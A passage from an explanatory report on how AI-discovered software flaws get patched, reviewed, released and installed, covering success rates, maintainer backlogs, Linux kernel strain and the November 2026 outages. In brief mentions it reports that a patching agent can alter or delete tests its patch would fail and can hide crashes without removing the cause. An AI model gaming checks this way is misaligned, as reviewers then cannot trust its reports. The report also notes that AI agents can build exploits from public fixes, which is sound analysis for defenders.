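| 1Password | 6 complex flaws | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 | All known attacks blocked, no harmful changes | 26% |
| Bui and colleagues | 100 in Python | Sonnet 4 | Developers' security tests and functional tests | 41% |
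| Le, Shi and Xing | 112 in C, C++, Go and Rust | Opus 4.7 | Developers' new tests | 61% |
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | 250 planted flaws | Opus 5.5 | Attacks blocked, functional tests | 67% |
| Team Atlanta | 63 planted flaws | Models from early 2026 | Automatic checks and review by hand | 71% |
| Wang and colleagues | 178 memory flaws | GPT-5.2 | Automatic checks, and experts agreed that the cause was gone | 72% |

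Four of the other studies used older models than 1Password did, so the age of its models can't explain its low figure. Loose checks in the other studies can't explain all of it either, since Team Atlanta also had people review the patches, as did Wang and colleagues.

The difficulty of the flaws probably matters most. 1Password deliberately chose flaws that required changes in several places, while many of the flaws in DARPA's contest needed only a standard repair, such as adding a missing length check. Zhang and colleagues found that two simple agents with a model from early 2025 could together fix 36 of the 63.

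Cost limits may also have mattered, but a few dollars are enough for many repairs. Opus 5.5 solved two-thirds of the CWE-bench tasks at a lower cost per attempt than either model in the 1Password study. Complex flaws may need a larger budget, and giving the same models more time on 1Password's six flaws would test this directly.

A project whose flaws resemble the missing length check can reasonably expect a success rate of around 70%. For flaws that run through several components, 1Password's 26% is a better guide. The results also suggest that much of the difficulty with patching comes from the limits of current models, tools and information. On the same 63 flaws, the best agents improved from 52% to 71% in about a year, and better tools and information raised success rates even when the model stayed the same.

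### What an imperfect checker lets through

Suppose 26 of 100 patches are clean, as in the 1Password study, and assume for illustration that a checker judges both clean and bad patches correctly 85% of the time. The checker accepts about 22 of the clean patches (0.85 × 26) and about 11 of the bad ones (0.15 × 74), so about a third of the 33 patches it accepts are bad. It also rejects about 4 clean patches.

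The same checker's approval is much more reliable if more of the patches are correct to begin with, or if a second checker with the same accuracy but unrelated mistakes also approves them.

| Situation | Accepted per 100 | Clean patches among them | Share clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 clean patches, one checker | 33.2 | 22.1 | 67% |
| 26 clean patches, two independent checkers | 20.5 | 18.8 | 92% |
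| 70 clean patches, one checker | 64.0 | 59.5 | 93% |

In practice, two checkers often make the same mistakes. If both run the same tests, the second adds nothing. With a single checker and only 26 clean patches, the defender would need to cut the share of bad patches the checker accepts from 15% to about 1.6% for 95% of the accepted patches to be clean.

Another option is to generate several patches and choose the best. Team Atlanta asked a model to choose among patches that came from different agents and had all passed the automatic checks. This usually worked at least as well as relying on the best single agent. Three candidates worked best on average, and adding more did not reliably help.

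Even an imperfect checker saves patch reviewers time. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 minutes to review one patch. At that rate, reviewing all 100 patches takes about 27 hours, while reviewing only the 33 that the checker accepted takes about 9. The reviewer still has to find the 11 bad patches among those 33, which are the hardest to recognize because they have already passed the checker.

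### What to demand before accepting a patch

The maintainer of the image library should be able to run the proof of vulnerability herself and see it crash the old version but not the new one. She should run the project's tests from a copy that the agent could not change, because an agent can alter or delete a test that its patch would fail.

She should also ask for a short explanation of the cause. If the patch changes only the line that crashed, the explanation has to show that nothing went wrong earlier. It should also list other places in the code with the same mistake, which here would include the function that copies titles. AI systems can help find these places. In DARPA's contest, one program contained the same mistake in five places, and three systems repaired some of them without a proof for each.

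The patch needs new tests for valid inputs as well as dangerous ones. Captions of 65 and 200 characters should work, because the image format allows them, and the library should safely reject one of 201. These limits should come from the format's specification, since an agent that misunderstands the format will write tests that repeat its mistake. For memory flaws, the maintainer should also run a fuzzer on the repaired library. One team in the contest fuzzed each patch for five minutes, and all the patches it submitted were correct, although its strict selection of which patches to submit may also have favored easier flaws.

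Unrelated changes belong in a separate patch because each one gives the maintainer more to check. Reviewers found them in 22% of Codex's patches and 28% of Kumushi's. Someone who knows the project should make the final decision on a patch, as Anthropic also recommended in its response to 1Password. Tests can show that a patch changes how the library behaves, but a person may have to decide whether users can accept the change.

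When attackers are already using a flaw, a patch that blocks the known attack can protect users for a while, provided that the maintainer labels it as temporary and keeps the report open until someone removes the cause. Le, Shi and Xing argue that a patch which hides a crash and breaks part of a feature is worse than no patch, because people will believe that the flaw is gone. That seems too strict when the need is this urgent.

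## Getting a fix accepted and released

Once the maintainer of the image library has a clean fix, someone who knows the code still has to review it and check that it won't break programs that use the library. Her fix makes room for captions of 200 characters instead of 64. If the phone maker built its app for the old version, the app may still allow exactly 64 characters for the caption and misread everything stored after it. She can ask everyone to rebuild their programs for the next major version, but older versions need a different fix that doesn't change the layout.

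Projects usually keep each supported old version in a separate copy of the code, called a stable branch. *Understanding the Practice of Security Patch Management across Multiple Branches* (2022) describes how open-source developers apply security patches to these branches and release fixed versions at regular intervals. A fix finished the day after a release has to wait for the next one.

Suppose a maintainer takes three weeks to look at a report, the fix takes two days to write, review takes two weeks, backports take one week, and the next release comes four weeks after that. Users then wait 72 days for the fix. An AI system that wrote the patch instantly would shorten the wait to 70 days.

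The wait for the maintainer's attention can also grow suddenly. In a simple model of a queue, where reports arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the average report spends

1 / (c − a) weeks

with the maintainer, where c is the number of reports she can handle per week and a is the number that arrive. If she can handle ten a week and eight arrive, the average is half a week. With 9.5 arriving it is two weeks, and with 9.9 it is ten. Above ten, the queue never stops growing. A maintainer who coped well last year can therefore fall far behind after a fairly small increase in reports.

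### Owners who scan their own code

Companies that search their own software have fixed many flaws quickly. The best-known case is Mozilla's Firefox browser. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes an early collaboration in which Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. According to Anthropic, tests of Mythos Preview then led Mozilla to fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times the number it had found with Opus 4.6 for Firefox 148. That pace may not last, because the first search with a new tool covers years of old code.

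Anthropic also reports that Claude Security customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after launch. It says this was faster than its open-source work largely because companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. Other large vendors have sped up too. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) quotes press reports that Microsoft fixed 206 flaws in its June 2026 update, 622 in July and 974 in September, and that Oracle fixed 1,449 in a single month. The Microsoft and Oracle figures include flaws that people found without AI.

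These totals show that owners can release far more fixes than they used to, but not what share of the known flaws they fixed. Anthropic doesn't say how many flaws Claude Security's customers found but didn't fix.

Owning the code may also matter less than having money to pay developers. Mozilla, Microsoft and Oracle all pay developers to fix their products. Curl's maintainers also own their code and welcome AI scans, but they were still overloaded in October.

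### Outsiders who report in bulk

Lbath and colleagues compiled the share of reports that led to a fix for each of nine cases, and grouped the cases by how the finder contacted the code's owner.

| Route | Program | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the owner's workflow | OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days, 2021 | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Selected reports | Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
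| Selected reports | Big Sleep, October 2026 | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Selected reports | FuzzingBrain, February 2026 | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| Bulk reports | syzbot, within 90 days, 2019 to 2023 | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Bulk reports | Patch the Planet, November 2026 | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Bulk reports | Anthropic, reviewed by an outside firm, November 2026 | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Bulk reports | Anthropic, sent directly, November 2026 | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
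| Bulk reports | XBOW on HackerOne, June 2025 | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

Big Sleep is Google's AI agent for finding flaws. FuzzingBrain and XBOW are AI systems from other developers. The security firm Trail of Bits runs Patch the Planet. Syzbot, which tests the Linux kernel automatically, and OSS-Fuzz were both running before AI models could find flaws.

Lbath and colleagues warn that the route alone may not explain these differences, because the programs searched different software and their reports varied in severity, accuracy and age. The OSS-Fuzz and syzbot figures count fixes made within 90 days of each report. Most of the others count every fix up to a cutoff date, so they include reports that maintainers had only just received. Big Sleep's 94% covers only 87 reports, few enough for someone to follow up on each one.

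The comparison between Anthropic's two routes has similar problems. Reports reviewed by an outside firm were about five times as likely to lead to a fix as those Anthropic sent directly. Review probably helps by removing false reports, but the reviewed flaws were also more serious. In May, Claude had rated only 175 of the 1,129 direct reports as high or critical severity.

OSS-Fuzz and syzbot offer the closest comparison because both are automated and send reports in large numbers. Within 90 days, developers fixed 71% of the flaws OSS-Fuzz reported and 26% of those syzbot reported. Kernel bugs may simply be harder to fix, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reporting route. But maintainers were already leaving most of syzbot's reports unfixed within that window before AI began to write bulk reports.

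### What happened to Anthropic's reports

Anthropic began a public count of its open-source reports on 22 May 2026, when it had written to 281 projects. By 2 November it had written to 680.

| | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Share patched | Not patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| Anthropic, 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

The share of reports patched doubled, but the number left unpatched tripled. On average, Anthropic added about 149 reports a week and maintainers patched about 23. The pace of patching barely changed. Garrity recorded 421 patches in about September, which works out to 20 to 25 a week both before and after. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the rest, even if no more reports arrived.

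The patched share is low only partly because some reports were recent. By November, all 1,596 reports from the May count were more than five months old, and even if all 629 patches had gone to them, about 60% would still have been unpatched. The true patched share could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic may miss fixes that maintainers release without an announcement, and some reports were duplicates or described bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix.

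Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the reports (71%), so the main delay comes after the reply. They seem to deal with the worst flaws first. As of May, they had patched 75 of the 530 reports that Anthropic counted as high or critical (14%), but only 22 of the other 1,066 (2%). Leaving minor flaws for later is often sensible, so the overall share of reports patched makes the situation look worse than it is.

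Anthropic said in May that a high- or critical-severity bug took an average of two weeks to patch. That average was probably too low, because the search was only a few months old and the slowest repairs had not yet finished.

Anthropic also has a backlog. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers through them. Some of the rest are duplicates, and Anthropic says limited capacity has delayed others.

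### How long fixes take

The best long record comes from the Zero Day Initiative. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the yearly median stayed between 96 and 119 days from 2016 to 2026. In the most recent quarter the median was 148 days, the highest in the series and well past the program's 120-day deadline. But the data for that quarter cover only six weeks and 28 fixed cases, so the rise may be due to chance.

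The median time to fix a flaw can stay steady while the backlog grows, because it covers only the flaws that vendors fixed. Suppose vendors receive 100 reports one year and fix 90 of them, with a median time of about 100 days. The next year they receive 200 reports and again fix 90, with the same median. The number of unfixed flaws has risen from 10 to 120. None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system, so the sample can't show how vendors handle AI reports.

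Google's Chrome team has been faster, and its times have improved. The median time to fix a flaw reported by an outsider was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and between 36 and 45 days in 2026. Reports that named an AI system as the finder took 16 to 26 days, possibly because they came with better evidence or described more urgent flaws. Chrome's record shows that a well-staffed team can quickly fix flaws that outsiders find with AI.

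### The Linux kernel in 2026

The Linux kernel has far more developers than most open-source projects, but AI has still strained it. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and oversees its releases, estimated that the last two versions contained about 20% more changes than earlier ones. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt* quotes him calling the bugs that AI finds "short-term pain" with long-term benefits.

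The same month, he complained that AI reports had made the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* recounts that different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools, and that developers spent their time forwarding reports or explaining that a bug had been fixed weeks earlier. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who manages the stable releases, said in the announcement for his talk *LLMs and the kernel security process* that the networking code was the worst affected. On social media, as gregkh, he showed a to-do list with 1,732 messages from the past few weeks about USB alone. Someone replied that nothing limits how many AI findings people send, and that projects have to sort out which ones matter.

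By August, large Linux updates had become normal. Before each new version, Torvalds publishes a series of test versions, called release candidates, that should need fewer and fewer changes. According to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*, the sixth candidate for version 7.2 contained more changes than any in years, and Torvalds attributed the number of fixes to reviews by AI tools.

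In the autumn, the first release candidate for Linux 7.4 was the largest first candidate in the kernel's history. But its size is a poor measure of AI's effect. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) notes that much of it came from Coccinelle, a tool that makes the same edit throughout the code.

When Torvalds released the second candidate on 8 November, he said that AI fixes had driven much of it and that he would stop pointing this out. He also said that Alexei Starovoitov, the lead developer of BPF, had told him that fixes for BPF were now arriving faster than new bug reports. BPF is the part of the kernel that runs small programs in a protected space. Torvalds thought most other areas hadn't reached that point, but that the situation might be starting to improve.

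Some coverage went further than Torvalds did. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* refers to "AI-written fixes" outnumbering bug reports in BPF, but Torvalds didn't say how many of the BPF fixes AI had written. Nobody has published the counts behind Starovoitov's remark. If he is right, BPF's developers can now handle more reports than they receive, so their backlog should shrink.

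That same week, Arm engineer Lorenzo Stoakes announced that he would stop reviewing kernel code outside the areas he maintains. Slashdot reports that AI-generated patches had gone from arriving weekly to making up half of what he reviewed. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* quotes his complaint about the time "wasted on AI slop".

His decision is consistent with the news from BPF. When AI writes more patches, fewer bugs lack a proposed fix, but reviewers have more patches to check. Many AI patches that pass the tests are still wrong, so reviewers can't approve them on test results alone.

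AI may also help with reviewing. The Linux kernel project now uses an AI system from Meta to review code, according to *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026). Nobody has yet published how much reviewing time it saves. The project has also stopped requiring contributors to label AI-assisted patches, which will make it harder to measure how much of the work AI does.

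### Missing backports and faster releases

A fix in the newest code doesn't protect anyone who runs an older version. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) interviews Nisimi, a researcher at the security company Orca. Nisimi describes projects that fixed a vulnerability in their main code but never added the fix to their latest release. He calls these cases backport gaps. The maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability, since the change description often mentioned the security advisory.

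Nisimi blames the way projects organise the work. Only the maintainers know which versions they still support, so one of them has to choose where each fix should go. Small teams tend to put new features first. Some projects have a label that should start an automatic backport, but nobody applies it, or the automation fails.

He says his scans have found thousands of gaps. His company sells security products, and he hasn't said how many of the results maintainers have confirmed, so the total is uncertain. Even a few hundred would matter, because an open-source project's public history shows everyone what each fix changed.

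Backport gaps should be easier to close than most of the backlog. Someone has already found the flaw and written a fix, and maintainers can use the same kind of scan to find the fixes they missed. AI can also help adapt the fix. Lbath and colleagues report that kernel maintainers merged every backport submitted to them from PortGPT, an AI agent built for the task.

Companies that distribute Linux face the same problem later in the process. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, moved to a two-week release cycle for its kernels in September 2026 because of the growing number of CVE records. If fixes become ready at random times, they wait an average of one week under a two-week cycle and four weeks under an eight-week cycle. Canonical also aims to offer a temporary workaround, where a safe one exists, within 24 to 48 hours of public disclosure, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds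 So Many Linux Bugs* (2026).

AI is only one cause of the pressure on Canonical. The Linux kernel project now issues its own CVEs, covering thousands of bugs, because it considers almost any kernel bug a potential security issue. Some of the increase in CVEs therefore comes from a change in how the project counts vulnerabilities.

### Keeping a flaw secret during the repair

Until a fix is released, coordinated disclosure protects users only if nobody else finds the flaw. Kernel developers now treat bugs found with AI as already public because several researchers often report the same bug on the same day.

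How long it is worth keeping a flaw secret depends on how often others find the same flaw. At the older rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, a flaw has almost a 99% chance of staying secret for 90 days. If others instead had a 10% chance of finding it each week, that chance would fall to about 26%, and even the chance of it staying secret for 30 days would be only 64%. Nobody has measured the current rate, which probably varies widely between a popular project like Linux and an obscure library.

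The PHP flaw that three parties reported was one such collision. VulnCheck describes another in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, where the security company AISLE had found a flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the same flaw.

Attackers may not need to find a flaw themselves. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can work out an exploit from public clues before the official announcement. He concludes that projects need to fix flaws and release the fixes faster.

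Handling a kernel bug in public lets more people help, but it also lets attackers read the discussion. The same trade-off applies to curl's public reports of minor flaws. Secrecy offers little protection for a flaw that several people found on the same day. But the kernel's rule also covers a flaw that only one person's AI system has found, and discussing that flaw in public may give attackers information they didn't have.

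### Which remedies help

Reports that include a patch seem more likely to get the flaw fixed. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers had merged 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet but had fixed only 24% of the flaws it reported. The program may have written patches for the easier flaws or the more responsive projects, so the patches might not explain the whole difference. Patches also save less time in projects like the kernel, where review is the bottleneck.

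Paying for review addresses that bottleneck. If each of Anthropic's 4,458 unpatched reports took ten hours of work at $100 an hour, clearing them would cost about $4.5 million, a small sum for the companies that depend on this software. Anthropic has started working with Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project that will help maintainers process reports. But funding can't supply reviewers immediately, because each of the 680 projects needs someone who knows its code well and whom the other maintainers trust to approve changes.

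Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they need more time to write patches. Anthropic says it decides whom to contact based on the severity of the findings and how many reports the maintainers already have. Slower reporting can help a project fix serious flaws first, though it doesn't help it fix more flaws overall. Suppose a project can fix four flaws a month, and a finder has 40 to report, eight of them serious. If the maintainers receive all 40 at once and fix them in random order, a serious flaw waits about five months on average. If the finder sends the serious ones first, the project fixes all eight within two months.

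However, the maintainers don't learn about some of the other flaws for most of a year, and an attacker might find one in the meantime. The order is also only as good as the severity ratings, and reviewers have often disagreed with Claude's.

Slower reporting will matter more as deadlines get shorter. The project in this example can meet Anthropic's new 30-day deadline for serious flaws only if it receives at most four reports a month. One finder can respect that limit, but if five finders each send four reports a month, the project still receives 20.

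## Installing the fix before an attack

After the image library's maintainer releases her fix, each phone remains vulnerable until the phone maker updates the app and the owner installs the update. Meanwhile, attackers can see from the public change which check was missing from the old version. In demonstrations, AI models have built working exploits from public fixes within hours.

A company that controls its customers' devices could deliver a fix before publishing the code. This is much harder when the fix is for a library that many products copy from a public project, and Lbath and colleagues list it as an open problem.

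### How quickly people install updates

Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines in which silent updates, which install without asking, reached half of the machines in 27 days. Updates that users had to install themselves took 41 days. By another estimate, a company can take more than six months to get a patch for the programs on employees' computers onto 90% of its machines.

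The table shows the effect of these delays, assuming the share of machines without the fix halves every 27 days with silent updates and every 41 days with manual ones. The last column shows a much faster rollout for comparison.

| Days after release | Still vulnerable, silent updates | Still vulnerable, manual updates | Still vulnerable, halving every 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 92% | 18% |
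| 30 | 46% | 60% | almost none |
| 90 | 10% | 22% | almost none |

If attacks begin on day 5, silent updates at the measured speed will have barely helped by then, but later updates still matter because attackers don't reach every machine on the first day. From day 5 onward, the average machine stays vulnerable for another 34 days with silent updates and 54 with manual ones, so silent updates cut the remaining exposure by more than a third. The later rows are probably too optimistic, because some machines are switched off for months and nobody maintains others. Programs that update silently may also be easier to update for other reasons, so silent updating may not explain the whole difference.

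The telecommunications company Verizon found that, in 2025, organizations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws it examined that attackers were already using. The figure is alarming because administrators had strong reason to fix these flaws first. It may also understate progress. If a flaw counts as fixed only once every affected machine has the patch, a company that patched 99 of its 100 servers counts the same as one that patched none. An attacker may need only the one unpatched server, but the first company is still much safer.

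### Two measures of time to attack

How much an installation delay matters depends on when attacks begin, and two widely quoted measures of that timing seem to disagree. One comes from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. Lbath and colleagues calculated the other from the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

| | Mandiant | CISA's catalogue |
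|---|---|---|
| Start | Release of the patch | Publication of the CVE record |
| End | First observed attack | CISA lists the flaw as exploited |
| Type of average | Mean | Median |
| Result | 63 days in 2018–2019, 5 in 2023, an estimated −7 in 2025 | 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 |

With a mean of −7 days, the first known attack came a week before the patch on average, but attackers may still have exploited most of the flaws only after the patch. For example, if attackers first exploit six flaws 4 days after the patch and two flaws 40 days before it, the mean is −7 days but the median is 4 days.

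Suppose the CVE record for each of the same eight flaws appears on the day of the patch, and CISA lists each flaw as soon as it has both a record and an attack. Six flaws then enter the catalogue after 4 days and two on day zero, so the median is 4 days and a quarter of the flaws are listed on the day their record appears. That share is close to the real catalogue's, where CISA lists between 24 and 30% of each year's entries on or before the day of the record. The two measures may therefore describe much the same attacks.

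An attacker's head start can be much longer than forty days. An older study found that attacks on flaws unknown to the public lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, so a few such cases can pull a mean far below zero. Faster installation can't prevent these early attacks because no patch exists yet. It can only end them once there is one. For the other six flaws in the example, a user who installs the patch within three days is safe.

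Each measure has other weaknesses. CISA waits for reliable evidence, so it may list a flaw some time after the first attack. Lbath and colleagues also counted only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of the record, which leaves out old flaws that attackers start exploiting later. Mandiant's mean depends on when somebody noticed an attack, so it can fall because investigators get better at spotting early ones.

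AI can't explain most of the fall in Mandiant's figure. The mean dropped by 70 days, and 58 of those came by 2023, before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software. Public exploit code hasn't appeared sooner. In 2026 it appeared a median of 5 days after the record, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025.

Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the steady figures in the catalogue. Defenders may be handling more flaws without slowing down, or attackers may not yet use AI on a large scale or in ways that the catalogue captures. The records aren't enough to tell which is right. The median could also stay steady despite many more attacks, for example if attackers used twice as many flaws at the same speed as before.

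Finding more flaws doesn't automatically lead to more attacks. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, titled its October review *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse: Discovery ≠ Exploitation*. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) includes the review in a list of names for the surge in flaws and reports that the monitoring company Dataminr questions whether the feared wave of break-ins is arriving. An attacker still has to choose a victim and get something of value, and one reliable exploit can work for months while many victims haven't installed the fix.

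### AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

The catalogue figures for 2026 cover only records published up to mid-July, so they exclude the autumn. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) says these attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

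The NCSC considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. Experts interviewed in September for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) had similarly argued that organizations could manage the threat with established security controls. But many organizations do not follow good security practice.

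By contrast, James Lindsay notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?*, published on 3 December, that by some measures ransomware and other destructive attacks had become less frequent in recent months. AI makes attacks easier to attempt, so attempts can multiply even as the number that cause serious damage falls. Ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, is also only one kind of attack, and a quiet theft may go undiscovered for months.

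October's theft of more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance is a poor example of slow patching, though Lindsay cites it as a sign that some organizations are already behind. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool, so faster updates alone might not have stopped it. Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to AI. Until investigators record the tools that attackers use, warnings like those from the NCSC and the FBI will remain the main evidence of a rise in AI-assisted break-ins.

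### The November outages

Installing a patch quickly also carries a risk, because the patch may break something. In May the NCSC told organizations to prepare for a "vulnerability patch wave". Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 170 flaws in October 2025, about 1,400 in October 2026 and 1,252 in November 2026. *Patch work* (Washington Spectator, 2026) points out that for each flaw fixed in November, security teams had to weigh the risk of an attack against the risk of disrupting other software.

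Suppose each fix has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disrupting something important at a particular company, independently of the others. If the company installs 170 fixes in a month, the chance of at least one disruption that month is about 16%. If it installs 1,400, the chance is about 75%, even though each fix is as reliable as before.

Many people therefore suspected patching when several large American systems failed within a week in November. The organizations gave the following explanations.

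| System | Stated cause |
|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12 November | A hidden defect in Windows that appeared under heavy load |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), 13 November | Work to replace copper wire with fiber-optic cable, which flooded an older system with data |
| JPMorgan Chase, the following week | A "software bug" |
| Apple, the following week | An "internal update" |

The National Security Agency (NSA) also lost its classified network for a time. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report from *The Washington Sun* that bank executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress the outages were caused by rushed fixes for flaws found with AI. The banks and agencies had found these flaws by running AI models on their own systems, and the fixes had temporarily overwhelmed them. The account comes from three unnamed people, and Stanciuc's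 outlet had not verified it.

Public statements were more cautious. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, told House lawmakers that these were separate outages "associated with maintenance and technical changes" and not a coordinated attack. *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (Waldvogel, 2026) reports that other federal officials and experts also thought the outages were unrelated. Rushed patching could still be a common factor, since organizations under the same pressure can make different mistakes. But "maintenance" covers much more than security patches. The FAA's cable work, for example, was an upgrade of old equipment, according to the official account.

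Several analysts quoted in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) found the patching explanation plausible, but Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, said that "no one has fully explained anything". He has a point, because the companies' short statements are as consistent with an ordinary software error as with a faulty security patch.

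Microsoft's failure is the best documented. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes it to a Windows defect that existed only in a configuration used by Exchange Online, the company's email service. At the time, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved onto the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft says the system could normally have handled all three at once.

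The July update had introduced the defect, which caused no trouble for about four months. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026), capacity was down 14%, which by itself would put about 16% more load on each remaining server. More than 80% of the affected servers then failed in a chain reaction. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that the outage reached 74 countries.

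Slashdot's headline calls the July update a "fix", but that word can refer to any repair, so it is weak evidence that the trouble began with a security patch. Even if it did, the patch was four months old by November. The outage shows that an update can do harm long after it seems safe, but we can't tell much from it about whether companies were rushing in November.

Lindsay considers a delayed flight or a few hours without online banking worth accepting to prevent a much more damaging attack. That is reasonable for the November outages, which ended quickly, but it would be less convincing for a hospital that lost its patient records during an emergency. The comparison also assumes that each hurried patch prevented an attack, but attackers never use most flaws.

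### What a large bank can spend

Repairing the flaws that AI finds can take a lot of labor. Faridi (2026), in *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses*, reports that the bank brought in roughly 1,000 contractors in the second quarter of 2026 to help about 3,000 of its own technical staff repair flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos and other AI models. The bank therefore enlarged its repair team by about a third within about three months of Anthropic unveiling Mythos Preview in April.

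Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, said the bank had spent hundreds of millions of dollars in a quarter. Kobie (2026), in *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*, notes that this total also covered work on money-laundering rules after a large fine, so outsiders can't tell how much the bank spent on software flaws. The bank also hasn't published how many flaws the 4,000 people fixed, so its experience can't show whether extra staff keep up with AI.

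### Organizations that patch slowly

Most organizations can't hire 1,000 contractors. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) uses the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that rely on old software, have too few security staff and install patches slowly. It cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks of release. In the same survey, 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

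Some businesses may also fail to follow their update policy, so the share that actually updates within two weeks could be lower. Even two weeks is longer than the typical 2 to 5 days between a CVE record and CISA's confirmation of an attack.

Murphy and Stone argue that neglecting security may have been rational. There were more vulnerable companies than skilled attackers, so a small company could reasonably expect not to be attacked. Suppose breaking into one company takes $5,000 worth of a skilled attacker's time and has a 5% chance of bringing in $50,000. The expected income is only $2,500, so the attacker leaves the company alone. If AI reduces the cost to $500, the average profit is $2,000, and the company becomes worth attacking even though its software hasn't changed.

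Even then, the owners may spend too little, because customers whose personal data the attacker steals bear part of the cost of a break-in, and the company rarely has to compensate them. Murphy and Stone therefore expect many companies to invest only after an attack has hurt them. They also think that catching up with today's best defenders won't be enough, since AI will help attackers act sooner.

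The rise reported by the NCSC fits this argument but does not confirm it, because the agency's warning doesn't show that attackers have shifted toward small or poorly defended organizations. One weakness in the argument is that AI could also make defense cheaper for the same companies, especially if their suppliers install the patches for them. A small business that uses online email and accounting services has much less software of its own to update, although it depends on companies like Microsoft to prevent break-ins and outages.

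Some equipment has no patch. Suppose a hospital scanner contains a ten-year-old copy of the image library and its manufacturer has gone out of business. Nobody can build the maintainer's new version into the scanner, and the hospital might not be able to afford a replacement. Hendrix and Faler quote a warning attributed to Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, that a much larger wave of flaws was a few months away and that "there won't be enough time to patch critical infrastructure". If he is right, more organizations will have to protect equipment without patching it.

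### How fast to install, and what to do first

Lbath and colleagues advise operators to install updates by default. They rate the evidence for this as moderate, meaning that someone other than a vendor has measured a benefit on real software. Automatic updates also help when one program contains another. A tool can detect that the phone maker's app uses an old version of the image library and propose the new one. In one study, software projects accepted 65% of such proposals for security updates, and 3% of the updates broke the build, the step that turns source code into a working program. Updates that build correctly and fail later are more worrying, because a failed build happens before the app reaches users.

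An administrator can limit such failures with a staged rollout. If she has 10,000 computers, she might update 100 on the first day and the rest on the second. An update that crashes computers immediately would then crash 100 of them instead of 10,000, but the other 9,900 stay vulnerable for an extra day. The method works well for faults that show up quickly, but it would probably have missed Microsoft's defect, which needed a special configuration and heavy load to appear. Undoing a faulty update is only a partial solution, because it brings back the old flaw.

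Whether an extra day of testing is worthwhile depends on how exposed the machine is. Suppose a break-in costs $1 million, and an untested update has a 2% chance of causing a $200,000 outage. If a day of testing halves that chance, it saves $2,000 on average, so the delay is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a break-in by less than 0.2 percentage points.

| | Server open to the internet | Computer on an internal network |
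|---|---|---|
| Chance of a break-in per day without the patch | 1% | 0.01% |
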